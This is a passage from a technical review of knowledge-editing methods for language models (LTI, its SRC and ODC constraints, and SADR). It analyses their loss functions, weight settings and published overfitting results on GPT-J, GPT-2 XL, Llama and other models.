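The order of the two distributions matters. LTI puts the edited model first, so the penalty is large when the edited model gives substantial probability to something with almost no probability under the reference, but much smaller when the edited model is overconfident. Suppose the reference gives "Steve Jobs" 50%, treating the name as a single token for simplicity. If the edited model gives it 100%, the penalty is log(1/0.5), or about 0.69. With the distributions swapped, the penalty would be infinite, because the edited model would give zero probability to words that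 have some probability under the reference. LTI's order therefore looks like the weaker option for a method meant to stop the edit target from becoming too likely.

### The edited-fact loss and the total

The remaining loss, *L<sub>N</sub>*, is ROME's edited-fact loss with *h* as the vector to be learned. Zhang and colleagues call it the New Knowledge Constraint. The random prefixes appear only in this loss, while SRC and ODC both use the plain prompt. The search then minimises a weighted sum:

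$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{SRC} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{ODC} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{N}$$

None of the three losses includes a question such as "When was Microsoft founded?", to which "Steve Jobs" would be the wrong answer, so any protection for Microsoft's other facts has to be indirect. In theory, SRC is more likely to provide it, because a constraint on the state at "Microsoft" carries over to every question that starts with the company's name, whatever the relation. ODC covers only one prompt. It can still affect the other answers by changing *h*, but nothing in its formula favours a vector that leaves them unchanged. One would therefore expect SRC to provide most of the protection, although the ablation in the same paper suggests the opposite.

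SRC also has a gap, because it compares the two runs at only one layer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME adds *h* at layer 18, and SRC compares the runs at layer 30. In between, the tokens after "Microsoft" can attend to its altered state and pick up "Steve Jobs" from there. A vector could in principle match the reference at layer 30 even though those tokens have already picked up the new answer.

### From h to the weights

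The search ends with a target vector:

$$v_* = v_s^l + h$$

ROME writes the target vector *v\** into the second MLP matrix with its usual rank-one update. LTI does not change the key *k\** or the Wikipedia statistic *C*, so it affects the edited model only through the vector *v\** − *Wk\**. This vector is approximately *h*, because the original MLP output *v<sub>s</sub><sup>l</sup>* is close to *Wk\** and differs only because ROME averages the key over several contexts. The losses can therefore change what the edited layer adds at "Microsoft", but not which inputs count as similar to "Microsoft". MEMIT-LTI uses the learned vector in place of δ, the change that MEMIT makes to the subject representation at its highest edited layer, and spreads it over several layers as MEMIT does.

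*MetaKE* (2026) criticizes such two-stage methods for searching for the vector without considering how well the weight update can write it. The criticism also applies to LTI, which computes all three losses on a network with *h* inserted by hand. ROME's update reproduces the target exactly for the averaged key, but the key at "Microsoft" in a real sentence is slightly different, and MEMIT aims only for a least-squares fit. LTI does not check whether the model with new weights still satisfies SRC and ODC.

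Zhang and colleagues write that the same constraints could be added to fine-tuning or MEND, since both also minimise a loss. With no separate vector *h*, the constraints would act directly on the weights in fine-tuning, or on the network that generates the weight update in MEND. They tested LTI only with ROME and MEMIT.

### Which layer to constrain

SRC only works above the edited layer, because *h* has no effect below it. Zhang and colleagues relied on evidence that attention from the last token of the prompt to the subject is closely tied to the model's answer in layers 30 to 40 of GPT-2 XL and 15 to 20 of GPT-J. They chose the lowest layer of each range for SRC, so that the subject's state would match the reference by the time attention starts to use it.

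They credit this evidence to Cohen and others, whose paper is about the side effects of edits. It sounds much more like the experiments in which Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject. Mor Geva is an author of both papers, so they would be easy to confuse. They also used layer 15 for Llama-2-7B, but cited no measurement for that model. ROME-LTI did about equally well with the constraint at other layers.

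### A KL divergence between hidden vectors

The formula for SRC takes the KL divergence between hidden states, but KL divergence compares probability distributions, whose entries are never negative and add up to 1. The next-token probabilities in ODC meet these conditions. A hidden state is a list of numbers, many of them negative, with no particular sum, so anyone computing SRC first has to turn each hidden state into a distribution somehow.

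Zhang and colleagues don't specify how they did this, in either the method section or the implementation appendix, so the exact form of SRC could only be determined from their code. The choice matters because different conversions would penalise quite different changes.

The simplest conversion is to apply softmax to the entries of the hidden vector. Softmax is the function that language models use to turn their final scores into probabilities:

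$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

If SRC uses it, adding the same number to every entry of the vector costs nothing, since the factor cancels. Large entries also count for far more than small ones. *PAIR* (2026), a paper about faster inference, derives the general approximation for small changes. For a softmaxed vector, the KL divergence is about half the squared change, weighted by a matrix that depends on the probabilities (the Fisher information). Written out for a change *e*, this is

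$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i p_i e_i^2 - \big(\sum_i p_i e_i\big)^2\Big)$$

The penalty is half the variance of the changes, with each entry weighted by its softmax probability. In a toy vector with the entries 5, 0 and −5, these probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. A small change to the entry at 0 is therefore penalized nearly 150 times as much as the same change to the entry at −5, although there is no reason to think that later layers make less use of large negative values. If one entry is much larger than the others, it holds almost all the probability, and the search can change most of the vector with almost no penalty.

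A second possibility is to multiply the hidden state by the model's output matrix and apply the softmax, which gives a distribution over vocabulary words. Geva and colleagues translated the state for "Iron Man" in much the same way. SRC would then require the hidden state for "Microsoft" to give the same distribution in both runs. It would penalize changes to the state that alter this distribution, but not changes that affect only the attention and MLPs of later layers.

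One could also treat each hidden state as the mean of a Gaussian with the same fixed standard deviation σ in every direction. The KL divergence is then the squared distance between the two hidden states divided by 2σ², so every direction counts equally.

These penalties can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so the published weight for SRC isn't enough to determine how strong its effect is. With softmax on the raw entries, SRC might have almost no effect. A weak experimental result for SRC could then be due to the conversion, so it would be poor evidence against constraining hidden states in general.

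### The weights on the losses

Zhang and colleagues set λ, the weight of SRC, to 0.0625 and β, the weight of ODC, to 0.0325 throughout. They varied α, the weight of the edited-fact loss, by model and method. The last column of this table is calculated from those weights, as explained below.

| Method | Model | α | Balance point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME-LTI | GPT-J | 0.0625 | 90% |
| ROME-LTI | GPT-2 XL | 0.15 | 99% |
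| ROME-LTI | Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | over 99.9% |
| MEMIT-LTI | GPT-J | 0.25 | over 99.9% |
| MEMIT-LTI | GPT-2 XL | 0.125 | 98% |
| MEMIT-LTI | Llama-2-7B | 0.125 | 98% |

The values of α follow no obvious pattern. GPT-J has the lowest value with ROME and the highest with MEMIT. The paper gives no rule for choosing α, so anyone applying LTI to a new model has to tune it.

The balance point shows how α and β trade off. The edited-fact loss keeps falling as the new answer approaches certainty, while ODC favours the reference's probability for it, *q*. Ignoring SRC and the random prefixes, and assuming that *h* can produce any output distribution, the weighted sum of the two losses is lowest at the probability *p* that satisfies

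$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta\,p}$$

The table uses *q* = 50%. In five of the six settings, the losses balance at 98% or more, so ODC does very little to keep the new answer below certainty. Only ROME-LTI on GPT-J has a noticeably lower balance point. ODC may still help by keeping the other continuations in their usual proportions. A search of a couple of dozen steps also may not reach the balance point.

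When the search stops could matter more. Zhang and colleagues built on the code of Meng and colleagues, which stops ROME's search when the total loss falls to 0.05. By then, the new answer typically has a probability of at least 95%. LTI multiplies the edited-fact loss by α, which is 0.0625 for GPT-J. If LTI kept the same threshold, the search on GPT-J could end when the edited-fact loss reached 0.05/0.0625 = 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 45%. For ROME-LTI on Llama-2-7B, the probability would be 87%. Both probabilities are lower limits, because SRC and ODC add to the total loss. A search that ends at 45% would probably overfit less than one that ends at 95%, even with both constraints removed. The published settings for LTI don't include a stopping rule, so it's unclear whether this happened, but a fair test would have to rule it out.

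The rest of the search came from the older methods. When Ye and colleagues ran MEMIT-LTI on Llama-3.1 in 2026, they kept the learning rate of 0.5, the limit of 25 steps, and the clamp on the length of the hidden vector.

### Two limits that the designers admit

LTI requires a model that follows its context. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well on models that are poor at in-context learning or whose existing knowledge is hard to override. They cite work by Baolong Bi and others, who found that such knowledge also makes methods that rely on the prompt alone less effective.

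Suppose that GPT-J, when prompted to imagine that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, still gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of only 1%. With the ROME-LTI weights, the balance point drops from 90% to about 44%, and ODC works against the edit. SRC would have a similar fault, because it would pull the subject's state towards one that still represents Microsoft as Bill Gates's company. If the model instead copies the new answer with near certainty, ODC adds little, because its target is almost the same as that of the edited-fact loss. ODC is most useful when the context-guided model gives the new answer a high probability but leaves some for other continuations.

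LTI's other limit is that it is designed for facts in the form of subject, relation and object. SRC needs a subject with a last token and a prompt that leads up to the new answer. A correction to a paragraph about how a court reached its decision has neither in any obvious place. Zhang and colleagues leave this kind of knowledge to future research.

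## Learn the Inference: results, and what happens when one constraint is removed

Zhang and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on EVOKE with and without LTI, using GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. In all six combinations of method and model, LTI made the edit target less likely as an answer to questions where it is wrong.

Each cell below gives the score without LTI and then with it, in percent. DP is the probability of the edit target, so lower is better. CAP is the probability of the correct answer. EOS is the share of questions on which the correct answer is more probable than the edit target, and AMS is the share on which it is more probable than the old answer.

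| | Paraphrase | Multi-hop DP | Multi-hop CAP | Multi-hop EOS | Multi-hop AMS | Subject EOS | Relation EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL**, unedited | 22.79 | 0.27 | 4.21 | 93.43 | 35.64 | 85.59 | 79.61 |
| ROME | 96.27 → 92.10 | 23.32 → 10.08 | 11.76 → 11.03 | 46.11 → 65.94 | 75.67 → 70.83 | 21.83 → 30.79 | 77.23 → 78.04 |
| MEMIT | 92.73 → 90.16 | 16.75 → 8.05 | 11.92 → 11.40 | 57.06 → 72.02 | 72.63 → 69.59 | 25.98 → 38.21 | 77.81 → 78.79 |
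| **GPT-J**, unedited | 15.47 | 0.27 | 5.20 | 94.16 | 30.66 | 80.35 | 84.28 |
| ROME | 99.27 → 96.27 | 41.03 → 11.12 | 17.96 → 17.17 | 34.91 → 69.83 | 80.92 → 77.43 | 6.77 → 28.38 | 79.64 → 81.86 |
| MEMIT | 95.23 → 91.03 | 25.80 → 16.35 | 18.49 → 17.01 | 50.49 → 61.44 | 75.67 → 70.31 | 17.69 → 29.91 | 82.14 → 82.84 |
| **Llama-2-7B**, unedited | 15.08 | 1.80 | 9.30 | 86.01 | 28.95 | 97.38 | 82.92 |
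| ROME | 93.60 → 89.42 | 21.66 → 15.55 | 24.98 → 23.48 | 63.99 → 70.32 | 77.37 → 71.53 | 45.63 → 57.42 | 81.11 → 81.36 |
| MEMIT | 96.80 → 91.71 | 30.47 → 14.15 | 22.29 → 21.31 | 48.18 → 67.52 | 81.75 → 74.60 | 23.36 → 47.60 | 78.08 → 80.30 |

The largest gain on two-step questions is for ROME on GPT-J, where the edit target's average probability falls from 41.03% to 11.12% and EOS doubles. In one example, an edit had placed the Lebanese town of Bhamdoun in Portugal. When asked for the capital of Bhamdoun's country, models edited with plain ROME and MEMIT answered "Portugal". With LTI, both answered "Lisbon", although the MEMIT-LTI model added that Lisbon is also known as Porto.

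LTI helps less with other questions about the edited subject. GPT-J edited with ROME-LTI prefers the correct answer on 130 of 458 such questions (28.38%). This is about four times as many as with plain ROME, but the unedited model prefers the correct answer on 368. Among the edited models, only Llama-2-7B with ROME-LTI exceeds 50%, and it is still 40 percentage points below the unedited Llama-2-7B.

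Relation specificity changes by at most 2.2 points because ROME and MEMIT had done little damage to it. On prefix distraction, where the new fact precedes a question about someone else, EOS rises by 5 to 17 points.

LTI lowers the paraphrase score by 2.6 to 5.1 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LTI weakens the link between the edit prompt and the new answer, and they consider the loss acceptable. Efficacy with LTI is 100% in all six cases, but the test is lenient because it only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. An edit that gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of 99.9% scores the same as one that gives it 60%.

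### The correct answer gains little

LTI lowers AMS in all six multi-hop reasoning cases, by 3.0 to 7.2 points. Multi-hop reasoning is the only overfit task for which Zhang and colleagues report AMS, so they are wrong to write that LTI improves AMS on most of these tasks. They also write that LTI improves the correct answer's probability on most of them.

Whether the correct answer becomes more likely depends on whether the edit should change it. In the three overfit tasks where the edit should leave the answer alone, the correct answer's probability (CAP) rises in 17 of 18 comparisons. In multi-hop reasoning, where the answer should change, CAP falls slightly in all six cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The old answer also becomes more likely in all six. For MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, its probability rises from 6.05% to 10.32%, which helps explain the drop in AMS.

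A weaker edit would produce much the same pattern, since it would leave the model closer to its unedited state on every task. But on multi-hop questions, LTI reduces the edit target's probability far more than the correct answer's, with relative drops of 28% to 73% versus 4% to 8%.

Most of the probability that the edit target loses goes to neither the old answer nor the correct one. For ROME on GPT-J, the edit target loses 29.9 points on multi-hop questions, the old answer gains 2.8, and the correct answer loses 0.8. About 28 points therefore go to other continuations, which might include a sensible sentence that reaches the answer later, or a different college.

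Llama-2-7B edited with MEMIT is a starker example. On other questions about the edited subject, LTI reduces the edit target's probability from 39.09% to 9.06%, but the correct answer's probability rises only from 8.93% to 10.86%, compared with 42.37% in the unedited model. So even after LTI has removed most of the overfitting, the correct answer has only about a quarter of its original probability. EOS partly hides this loss because it only compares the correct answer's probability with the edit target's.

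Users probably care most about how often the correct answer beats both the edit target and the old answer. The published scores don't include this share, but it must be at least the sum of EOS and AMS minus 100%, and at most the smaller of the two. On GPT-J, it is between 16% and 35% for plain ROME and between 47% and 70% with LTI, so LTI increased it even in the worst case. In the other five cases the two ranges overlap, so the averages don't show whether the share rose.

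### Removing one constraint

Zhang and colleagues removed the Subject Representation Constraint (SRC) and the Output Distribution Constraint (ODC) from ROME-LTI one at a time and reran EVOKE to see what each constraint contributes.

Without ODC, ROME-LTI performed about as well as plain ROME. Without SRC, it still improved on ROME, but by less than the full method. The full method's lead was clearest on multi-hop reasoning and prefix distraction. The paper shows these results in a bar chart and describes them in words, but doesn't give the size of the gaps or name the model. The choice of model could matter, since the weight on the edited-fact loss for ROME-LTI is more than five times as large on Llama-2-7B as on GPT-J.

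| Constraints in the loss | Result on the overfit tasks |
|---|---|
| Neither (plain ROME) | Severe overfitting |
| SRC only | Similar to plain ROME |
| ODC only | Better than plain ROME |
| Both | Best |

(Plain ROME is not quite LTI with both constraints removed, because ROME's own loss includes the penalty on changes after "Microsoft is a".)

The effect of SRC thus depends on whether ODC is present. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for SRC's poor results alone, that converting hidden states into distributions made its penalty too small to matter. A penalty that small would have made no difference alongside ODC either. SRC's small effect alone is still surprising, since in theory it should protect Microsoft's other facts more than ODC does.

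Zhang and colleagues suggest that, without ODC, the edited-fact loss may push the search to maximise the probability of *o\**, which could reduce the influence of SRC. They have no direct evidence for this, because they did not measure the gradients of the three losses and kept the weight on SRC at 0.0625 in every experiment.

The same chart compares ROME-LTI with ROME plus data augmentation, which adds true facts about the same subject to the search. ROME-LTI had the higher EOS on all four overfit tasks. The subject specificity result is especially strong evidence for LTI, because GPT-4o wrote the extra facts in the same form as that task's test questions.

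The ablation also suggests that early stopping is not a good explanation for the full method's advantage over ROME. LTI gives the edited-fact loss a small weight, so it might have reached ROME's stopping threshold of 0.05 sooner and overfitted less for that reason alone. If the SRC term is small by the time the new answer is fairly likely, the version without ODC would also have stopped early and should have overfitted less than ROME, but it did not. If the SRC term is large at that point, it would have kept the total loss above 0.05 and prevented the full method from stopping early, yet the full method overfitted least. Early stopping might still explain part of the gain in the version without SRC, whose total loss could fall below 0.05 quite soon.

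### Moving SRC to another layer

Zhang and colleagues also varied the layer at which SRC compares the two hidden states. The scores fluctuated a little, but ROME-LTI still performed much better than plain ROME on every overfit task. The researchers suggest that matching the hidden state at one layer also brings nearby layers closer to the reference, and that constraining the right token may matter more than choosing the right layer.

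This is plausible because each layer adds its output to the previous hidden state, so neighbouring layers have similar states. But plain ROME is the wrong baseline for this test, because every version in the sweep kept ODC, which improves on ROME by itself. Showing that SRC works at many layers would require comparing each version with ROME-LTI without SRC. If SRC contributes only a modest part of the total gain, moving it would change little even if it worked at some layers and failed at others.

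### How ODC limits the edited-fact loss

The idea that the edited-fact loss overwhelms SRC can be examined through the gradients. Write *z* for the logits, the scores that softmax turns into the next-token probabilities *p*. The derivative of the edited-fact loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_N}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = o^*]$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of *o\** is *p*(*o\**) − 1, and with respect to any other token's logit it is that token's probability. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the logit of *o\** and lowers all the others. The derivatives shrink as *p*(*o\**) approaches 1 but never reach zero.

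For ODC, with *q* as the context-guided model's distribution, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p\|q)}{\partial z_i} = p_i\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - D_{KL}(p\|q)\right)$$

This is zero when the two distributions match. Once the edited model gives *o\** more probability than the reference does, the derivative for *o\** turns positive and gradient descent lowers its logit. The two losses then push the probability of *o\** in opposite directions, and their weighted sum is lowest when that probability is between *q*(*o\**) and 1.

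A simplified example, which does not come from the LTI paper, shows where. Suppose that there are only two possible answers, "Steve Jobs" and "Bill Gates", and that the context-guided model gives "Steve Jobs" 60%. Ignore SRC and the random prefixes, and assume that the search can produce any probability *p* for "Steve Jobs". It then minimises

$$F(p) = -\alpha\log p + \beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{0.6} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.4}\right]$$

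Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance-point condition for *q* = 0.6:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} + \frac{\alpha}{\beta p}$$

The published weights for ROME-LTI on GPT-J, α = 0.0625 and β = 0.0325, give a solution of *p* ≈ 0.923. With α = 0.25, the value for MEMIT-LTI on the same model, the solution is *p* ≈ 0.9997. The next table shows, in thousandths, how strongly each weighted loss pushes on the logit of "Steve Jobs" as *p* approaches the solution. The edited-fact loss pushes the logit up and ODC pushes it down.

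| Probability of "Steve Jobs" | Edited-fact loss, α = 0.0625 | Edited-fact loss, α = 0.25 | ODC, β = 0.0325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 50.0 | 5.1 |
| 92% | 5.0 | 20.0 | 4.9 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

With the smaller α, ODC is nearly as strong as the edited-fact loss at 92% and twice as strong at 99%. With the larger α, ODC is only about half as strong as the edited-fact loss even at 99%.

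Having only two answers is less of a restriction than it looks. With a full vocabulary, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{KL}(p\|q) = D_{KL}^{(o^*\ \text{vs. rest})} + \big(1-p(o^*)\big)\,D_{KL}^{(\text{among the rest})}$$

The second part is zero when the other tokens keep their proportions from the reference. The edited-fact loss doesn't depend on those proportions, so the best solution keeps them unchanged, and *p*(*o\**) is the same as in the example. Because of the factor in front of the second part, ODC barely constrains the proportions once the new answer is nearly certain. The factor is 0.08 when *p*(*o\**) is 92% and 0.0003 when it is 99.97%.

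A limit of 92% after the edit prompt can help with other prompts because 92% and 99.97%, though both close to certainty, are far apart in log-odds. If "Steve Jobs" starts at 1% after the edit prompt, the search has to raise its log-odds by 7.1 to reach 92.3% and by 12.7 to reach 99.97%. Suppose the same vector is half as effective after an unrelated question about Microsoft, where "Steve Jobs" starts at 0.63%, GPT-J's average for the edit target on such questions. Its probability there would rise to about 18% in the first case and 78% in the second. The factor of one half is arbitrary, but more generally, getting the last few percent on the edit prompt takes a large change in the vector, which also affects other questions.

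### How well the published results fit

If this account is right, LTI should reduce overfitting most where α is smallest. Here are the six settings in order of α, with the percentage by which LTI reduced the average probability of the edit target:

| Setting | α | Reduction, multi-hop | Reduction, subject questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME-LTI, GPT-J | 0.0625 | 73% | 81% |
| MEMIT-LTI, GPT-2 XL | 0.125 | 52% | 67% |
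| MEMIT-LTI, Llama-2-7B | 0.125 | 54% | 77% |
| ROME-LTI, GPT-2 XL | 0.15 | 57% | 46% |
| MEMIT-LTI, GPT-J | 0.25 | 37% | 40% |
| ROME-LTI, Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 28% | 34% |

The order is perfect on subject questions and nearly perfect on multi-hop questions. But there are only six settings, which also differ in model and method, and Zhang and colleagues chose α separately for each. A smaller α also gives SRC more influence, so the pattern supports the idea that the constraints compete with the edited-fact loss but doesn't show which constraint is responsible. Running one model with several values of α would be a much better test.

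ODC's tiny penalty for overshooting also weakens the example as an explanation. With the smaller α, the weighted total rises only from 0.0138 at the best point to 0.0166 at complete certainty. LTI keeps ROME's high learning rate of 0.5, and steps that large could easily pass a minimum this shallow. The learning rate may well matter more than the constraints, since Ye and colleagues later got less overfitting on Llama-3.1 from plain MEMIT with a lower rate than from MEMIT-LTI.

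A more direct approach is to stop rewarding the new answer once it is likely enough. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, start from the same problem with cross-entropy and replace it with a loss that falls to zero once the target's probability reaches a threshold, set at 85% in their main experiments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{odds} = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

They also argue that a KL penalty on the full distribution at the answer position would work against the edit, because the unedited model gives the new answer a low probability. The conflict is milder in LTI because its reference model is given the new fact, but the example shows that it remains whenever the reference gives the new answer a probability below 1. KLOD avoids the conflict by removing the new answer from both distributions and comparing only the proportions among the other tokens. This comparison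 lacks the factor that weakens ODC's protection as the new answer's probability approaches 1.

Jeong and colleagues applied this loss to fine-tuning. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, KLOD had a locality score of 44.75%, compared with 1.87% for LocFT-BF, one of the fine-tuning methods closest to it. Both succeeded on over 99% of the edits. KLOD did worse on paraphrases, at 47.37% compared with 55.83%, but on Qwen2.5-7B it did better on both locality and paraphrases. These results come from thousands of edits made by fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about a single ROME edit, but they suggest that an edit can succeed without making the new answer as likely as possible.

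### Why SRC sets no such limit

ODC's penalty depends only on the output. If "Steve Jobs" has a probability of 99% and the reference probability is 60%, the divergence in the two-answer example is 0.46, whichever hidden vector produced that output. SRC's penalty depends on how far the state at "Microsoft" has moved, and even a small move can change the output greatly.

Suppose that SRC behaves like a squared distance, ½*c*‖*v* − *v*<sub>ref</sub>‖², and that moving the subject's state by one unit in the most effective direction raises the log-odds of "Steve Jobs" by *g*. Going from 60% to 99% takes an increase of 4.19, and therefore a distance of 4.19/*g*. The penalty is

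$$\frac{c}{2}\left(\frac{4.19}{g}\right)^2 \approx \frac{8.8\,c}{g^2}$$

Doubling *g* cuts the penalty to a quarter. Gradient descent on the edited-fact loss tends to find directions with a large *g*, where vectors change the output a lot over a small distance. SRC would still restrain the search somewhat, but nothing would tie the limit to a sensible probability for the new answer. The search can also avoid part of the penalty by acting through the layers below SRC's comparison.

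The reference state may be a poor guide as well. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) examined how language models come to produce either a fact they have learned or a false one in the prompt. The attention heads that most strongly promoted the false answer copied it from the word where it appeared in the prompt to the end. Even the heads that favoured the true answer mostly attended to that word, and lowered its score. A later reproduction study, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), summarises the original finding by saying that the model encodes the true answer at the subject's position and the false one at the position of the word that states it.

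LTI's reference prompt has almost the same form, so the context-guided model is more likely to copy "Steve Jobs" without much change to its state at the second "Microsoft". SRC would then work against the edit. But a state that still represents Bill Gates's company could help protect Microsoft's other properties, which would fit the finding that SRC is useful once ODC is in place.

However, the edited-fact loss may not simply overwhelm SRC, because its gradient shrinks as the new answer becomes more likely. In the two-answer example, its gradient with respect to the logit falls from 0.025 when that answer's probability is 60% to 0.0006 at 99%. Even if SRC has little influence at the start of the search, it should therefore gain influence later, and could then pull the subject's state back towards the reference. The loss can overwhelm SRC only if the search ends before this has much effect,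 which is quite possible with a limit of about 20 steps, or if SRC's own gradient is very weak.

Recording the gradient of each loss at every step would show whether the edited-fact loss dominates. A second test would remove ODC and raise the weight on SRC, say tenfold. If SRC had only been too weak relative to the edited-fact loss, overfitting should fall while the edit still works. If instead the reference state contains little of the new fact, a heavier SRC should make the edit start to fail.

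## SADR and REACT: constraining attention and steering hidden states

LTI's Subject Representation Constraint (SRC) acts on the hidden state at the subject's name, but it did little to reduce overfitting without ODC. That hidden state can affect the answer only through attention, which carries information from the subject to the end of the prompt. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the attention with a penalty called Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR).

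They tested it on 1,683 false facts, using two scores that correspond to EVOKE tasks. The relation score, which EVOKE calls subject specificity, covers other questions about the edited subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower after an edit that places it in New York. The distracted-neighbour score, which EVOKE calls prefix distraction, covers questions about something else, asked right after the new fact is stated. Like EOS, both scores give the share of questions for which the true answer is more probable than the edit target. On GPT-J, a ROME edit lowers the relation score from 79.73% to 11.94% and the distracted-neighbour score from 61.99% to 30.42%.

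### Evidence of attention drift

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights add up to 1. Attention drift is the change in these weights after an edit, especially a rise in the last prompt token's weight on the edited subject.

Wang and colleagues first traced which modules contribute to the edited model's errors. They ran the edited GPT-J on distracted-neighbour questions, recorded the output of every module, and copied these outputs into the unedited model, six layers at a time. Copying MLP outputs from around the edited layer lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 4.59 percentage points. Copying attention outputs at the last token from the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points. The whole edit lowered it by 5.26 points. The two separate drops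 add up to more than this, presumably because they are stages of one process, in which the edited MLP changes the subject's state and attention then carries the change to the last token. This experiment can't show that the attention weights cause the errors, since unchanged weights would also carry more of the new answer once the subject's state contains more of it.

Across test questions, the probability of *o\** correlated more strongly with the total drift in attention weights than with the distance the edit moved the subject's hidden state. The correlations with attention drift were 0.49 for distracted-neighbour questions and 0.62 for relation questions, compared with 0.01 and 0.31 for hidden-state distance.

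The second pair of numbers may help explain why SRC did so little alone, because the size of the movement barely predicts the failure. This explanation is tentative because SRC measures distance from the context-guided model's state, whereas this test measured it from the original state. Also, if the clamp on the vector's length stops many edits at the same relative distance, the distances vary too little to correlate with failure.

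Wang and colleagues also argue that the largest rise in a single head's attention to the subject matters most. This measure has correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, compared with 0.43 and 0.50 for the change summed over all heads. These gaps are small, and on relation questions the total drift in all the weights correlates more strongly than either measure.

The patching test is much stronger evidence because it intervenes on the attention weights. Wang and colleagues ran the edited model but replaced its attention weights in ten consecutive layers with the unedited model's weights for the same prompt, leaving the subject's altered state in place. On distracted-neighbour questions, the probability of the edit target fell by 54.0% in relative terms and that of the correct answer rose by 28.6%. On relation questions, the edit target's probability fell by 89.6% and the correct answer's rose by 739.2%.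 Restoring only the weight between the last token and the last subject token had nearly the same effect.

The 739% gain is hard to reconcile with the paper's other averages. After editing with ROME, the correct answer's average probability on relation questions is 3.29%, so a 739% gain would raise it to about 28%, three times the unedited model's 8.83%. The patching test may have used a different set of questions. The drop in the edit target's probability doesn't have this problem.

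### A ceiling on attention to the subject

SADR adds a third term to the loss that ROME minimises when it searches for the target vector *z*:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{L}_{edit}(z) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{essence}(z) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{SADR}(z)$$

The first two terms are ROME's edited-fact loss and its penalty on changes after "Microsoft is a". The new term compares attention weights before and after the edit:

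$$\mathcal{L}_{SADR}(z) = \underset{S}{\text{mean}}\ \sum_{(l,h)\,\in\,H(S)} D_{KL}\big(A_{l,h}\,\big\|\,A^{z}_{l,h}\big)$$

Here *S* is the edit prompt with a random prefix, and SADR averages over several such prompts. For head *h* of layer *l*, *A<sub>l,h</sub>* holds the attention weights from the last token of *S* to all tokens in the unedited model, and *A<sup>z</sup><sub>l,h</sub>* holds the same weights with the trial vector in place. Attention weights are already a probability distribution, so SADR can compute the KL divergence directly, without the kind of conversion that leaves SRC's exact form unclear.

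The set *H*(*S*) contains the heads that SADR restrains:

$$H(S) = \big\{\,(l,h) : A^{z}_{l,h}[s] \;>\; \max_{h'} A_{l,h'}[s]\,\big\}$$

SADR penalises a head only if its last token now gives the subject more attention weight than any head in that layer did in the unedited model. Suppose a layer has three heads that originally give "Microsoft" weights of 10%, 25% and 40%. If the trial vector changes these to 35%, 30% and 70%, SADR penalises only the third head, because the other two remain below 40%, even though the first head's weight has more than tripled. The search can therefore still use attention to install the new fact, up to the layer's original maximum.

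Wang and colleagues tested this rule against restraining every head, at several settings of γ. The selective version did better on both edit success and specificity, so some extra attention to the subject seems harmless or even useful. Because the penalty slows the search, they raised the limit with ROME from 20 steps to 80. An edit to GPT-J took 9.65 seconds, up from 7.80.

### Results with ROME

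Each cell gives the score in percent without SADR and then with it.

| ROME on | Relation | Unedited | Distracted neighbour | Unedited | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 19.28 → 29.87 | 85.66 | 47.05 → 50.51 | 56.03 | 91.24 → 89.81 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 11.94 → 27.75 | 79.73 | 30.42 → 49.35 | 61.99 | 99.58 → 96.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.38 → 47.67 | 92.66 | 52.21 → 58.51 | 64.25 | 99.52 → 96.90 |
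| Llama-2-13B | 34.89 → 56.29 | 94.92 | 55.67 → 59.47 | 62.59 | 97.14 → 94.16 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 15.11 → 34.89 | 83.76 | 8.84 → 34.95 | 58.34 | 98.75 → 96.13 |

SADR recovers much of the loss on distracted-neighbour questions. On GPT-J, it raises the correct answer's average probability on these questions from 10.45% to 14.16%, slightly above the unedited model's 13.81%. Relation scores also improve but stay far below those of the unedited models. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit may erase or obscure other facts about the subject. This would explain the smaller recovery, since limiting attention to the altered state can't restore information that state has lost.

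The paraphrase scores count a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, so they understate the loss on paraphrases. For GPT-J, the score drops by only three points, while the new answer's average probability on paraphrases drops from 76.93% to 53.73%.

With SADR, the new answer still has a probability of 99.26% after the edit prompt, compared with 99.39% for plain ROME. ODC may work by keeping that probability from rising too far, but SADR reduces overfitting without doing so. SADR's only output constraint is ROME's essence penalty, at the weak setting of 0.0625, so a constraint on internals can be effective without a strong output constraint. On GPT-J with ROME, SADR performs very similarly to LTI, which scored 28.38% on subject specificity and 96.27% on paraphrases. Nobody seems to have run the two on the same questions, so the match may be partly luck. Still, SRC's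 poor results when used alone seem to reflect a weakness in its particular way of penalising the subject's state.

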